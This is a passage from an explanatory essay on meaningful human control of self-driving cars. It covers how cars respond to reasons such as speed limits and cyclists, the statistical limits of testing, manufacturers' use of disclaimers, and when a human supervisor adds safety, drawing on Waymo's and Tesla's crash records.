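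It is less helpful on the foggy street where the legal limit is 25 mph, the driver wants to go 15 and the car's profile might set the speed at 24. The driver's choice is the most cautious, and there is no good legal or commercial reason to overrule it. It would be sensible to treat the legal limit as a maximum and let the driver set a lower one, unless driving slowly would endanger others. But the law can't always come first, because a car sometimes has to cross a line it isn't legally allowed to cross to get past a parked delivery van.

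*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, divides reasons into moral ones such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. Drivers have a much stronger claim to choose where they go than whether to obey the speed limit. But one manoeuvre can involve several kinds of reason. Passing close to a cyclist may be a tactical choice for the driver, but it also affects the safety of the cyclist, who never agreed to take part.

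A system can also track bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. By the same logic, a car that speeds because its driver wants it to may be under meaningful human control. The standard helps identify who is responsible but doesn't guarantee the car is safe.

### Measuring tracking in a learned policy

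Tracking depends on how the car's behaviour changes with circumstances, so testers can measure some of it from outside, even though engineers can't find a list of reasons inside an end-to-end policy. They can run the same scene with and without a child at the kerb, or with a school zone active and inactive, and see whether the car responds appropriately. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies a related idea to planned paths, judging them by how well they fit human reasons.

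Such tests can't cover everything. If a car responds correctly in 100 independent test scenes, its failure rate in scenes of that kind could still be about 3%, since a car with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people will have to choose a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A car would need a far stricter threshold than 100 tests could establish.

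Testers also have to vary the right conditions. In the CW-Net tests, backup braking hid the planner's failure to respond to a cyclist. This account applies to the whole system, including the backup, but a test that varied only whether a cyclist was present, and not the car's speed, could still give a misleadingly good result.

Asking drivers whether they feel in control can't replace measuring how they respond. George and colleagues based their survey on three of the four properties of meaningful human control, but drivers who felt more in control didn't tend to react faster.

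### Keeping a human nominally in charge

A manufacturer could protect itself by arguing that the driver was in control because they had a brake pedal, had received a manual and had accepted responsibility. George and colleagues cite evaluations of commercial systems in which drivers often misjudged how well they or the car could react, while manufacturers used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility.

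Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly reject treating people as scapegoats, and their third property rules out responsibility without ability. The original tracing condition is easier to abuse, because being "in the position to understand" the system can be enough to satisfy it. The Gothenburg drivers who crashed had all heard about the system's limits beforehand. If a warning is enough to put people in that position, almost any disclaimer would satisfy the condition.

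Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a disclaimer insufficient and want research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice, with new training and licensing where necessary. A regulator could build on this by requiring evidence that ordinary owners catch particular kinds of error in time. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the kinds that most attentive owners miss, regardless of what the manual says.

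### The case for removing the supervisor

Some cars may be safer with no supervisor at all. Suppose a system makes *e* dangerous errors in a million miles, its supervisor corrects a share *c* of them, and the supervisor's own mistaken interventions create *h* new dangers. If all these are equally harmful, supervision helps only when:

c × e > h

If a driving system makes ten errors in a million miles, a supervisor who catches half of them prevents five. Even if that person also creates one new danger, supervision is well worthwhile. But if the system improves to one error in a million miles, the same supervisor prevents only half an error on average and still creates one danger. The supervisor may do even worse in practice, because people pay less attention as errors become rarer. Removing the pedals eliminates one way a person can create danger, because nobody in the car can then floor the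 accelerator.

There is evidence that cars can drive safely without a human supervisor. Waymo reports in its letter that, over their first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars can prevent many of those deaths, insisting on a human supervisor on principle could result in more deaths. Removing the driver also makes it clearer that the company is responsible.

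This is a strong argument for a system with a record like Waymo's, but one company's record doesn't show that another's cars are safe. Tesla's robotaxis had driven about a million miles unsupervised when the Cybercab entered service, some 200 million fewer than Waymo's, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Tesla uses an American average of one major collision every 0.7 million miles. At that rate, a human driver would have a 24% chance of covering a million miles without one, so even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence that the robotaxis are safer.

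Tesla's much larger record with supervised cars can't fill the gap, because it reflects drivers' corrections as well as the system's driving. In June 2026, two senators also disputed how Tesla calculates this record. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), they objected that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcome and compares its newer cars with the whole American fleet. They also questioned why Tesla counts crashes only up to five seconds after the system switches off, when NHTSA uses a 30-second window.

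Waymo's figures show that cars without a supervisor can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This isn't evidence that a supervisor would make those cars less safe, because the figures compare them with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. Without supervisors, a company can still control its cars by deciding where they may drive, investigating their errors and taking the whole fleet off the road if necessary. This is meaningful control only if someone at the company knows when the cars are failing and accepts responsibility for acting on it.

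Passengers will sometimes have reasons to stop that the car can't detect, such as feeling ill or smelling smoke. They need a reliable way to make the car pull over, though they don't need a steering wheel for this. The car should normally choose where to stop, because stopping at once in a lane with moving traffic could cause a crash.
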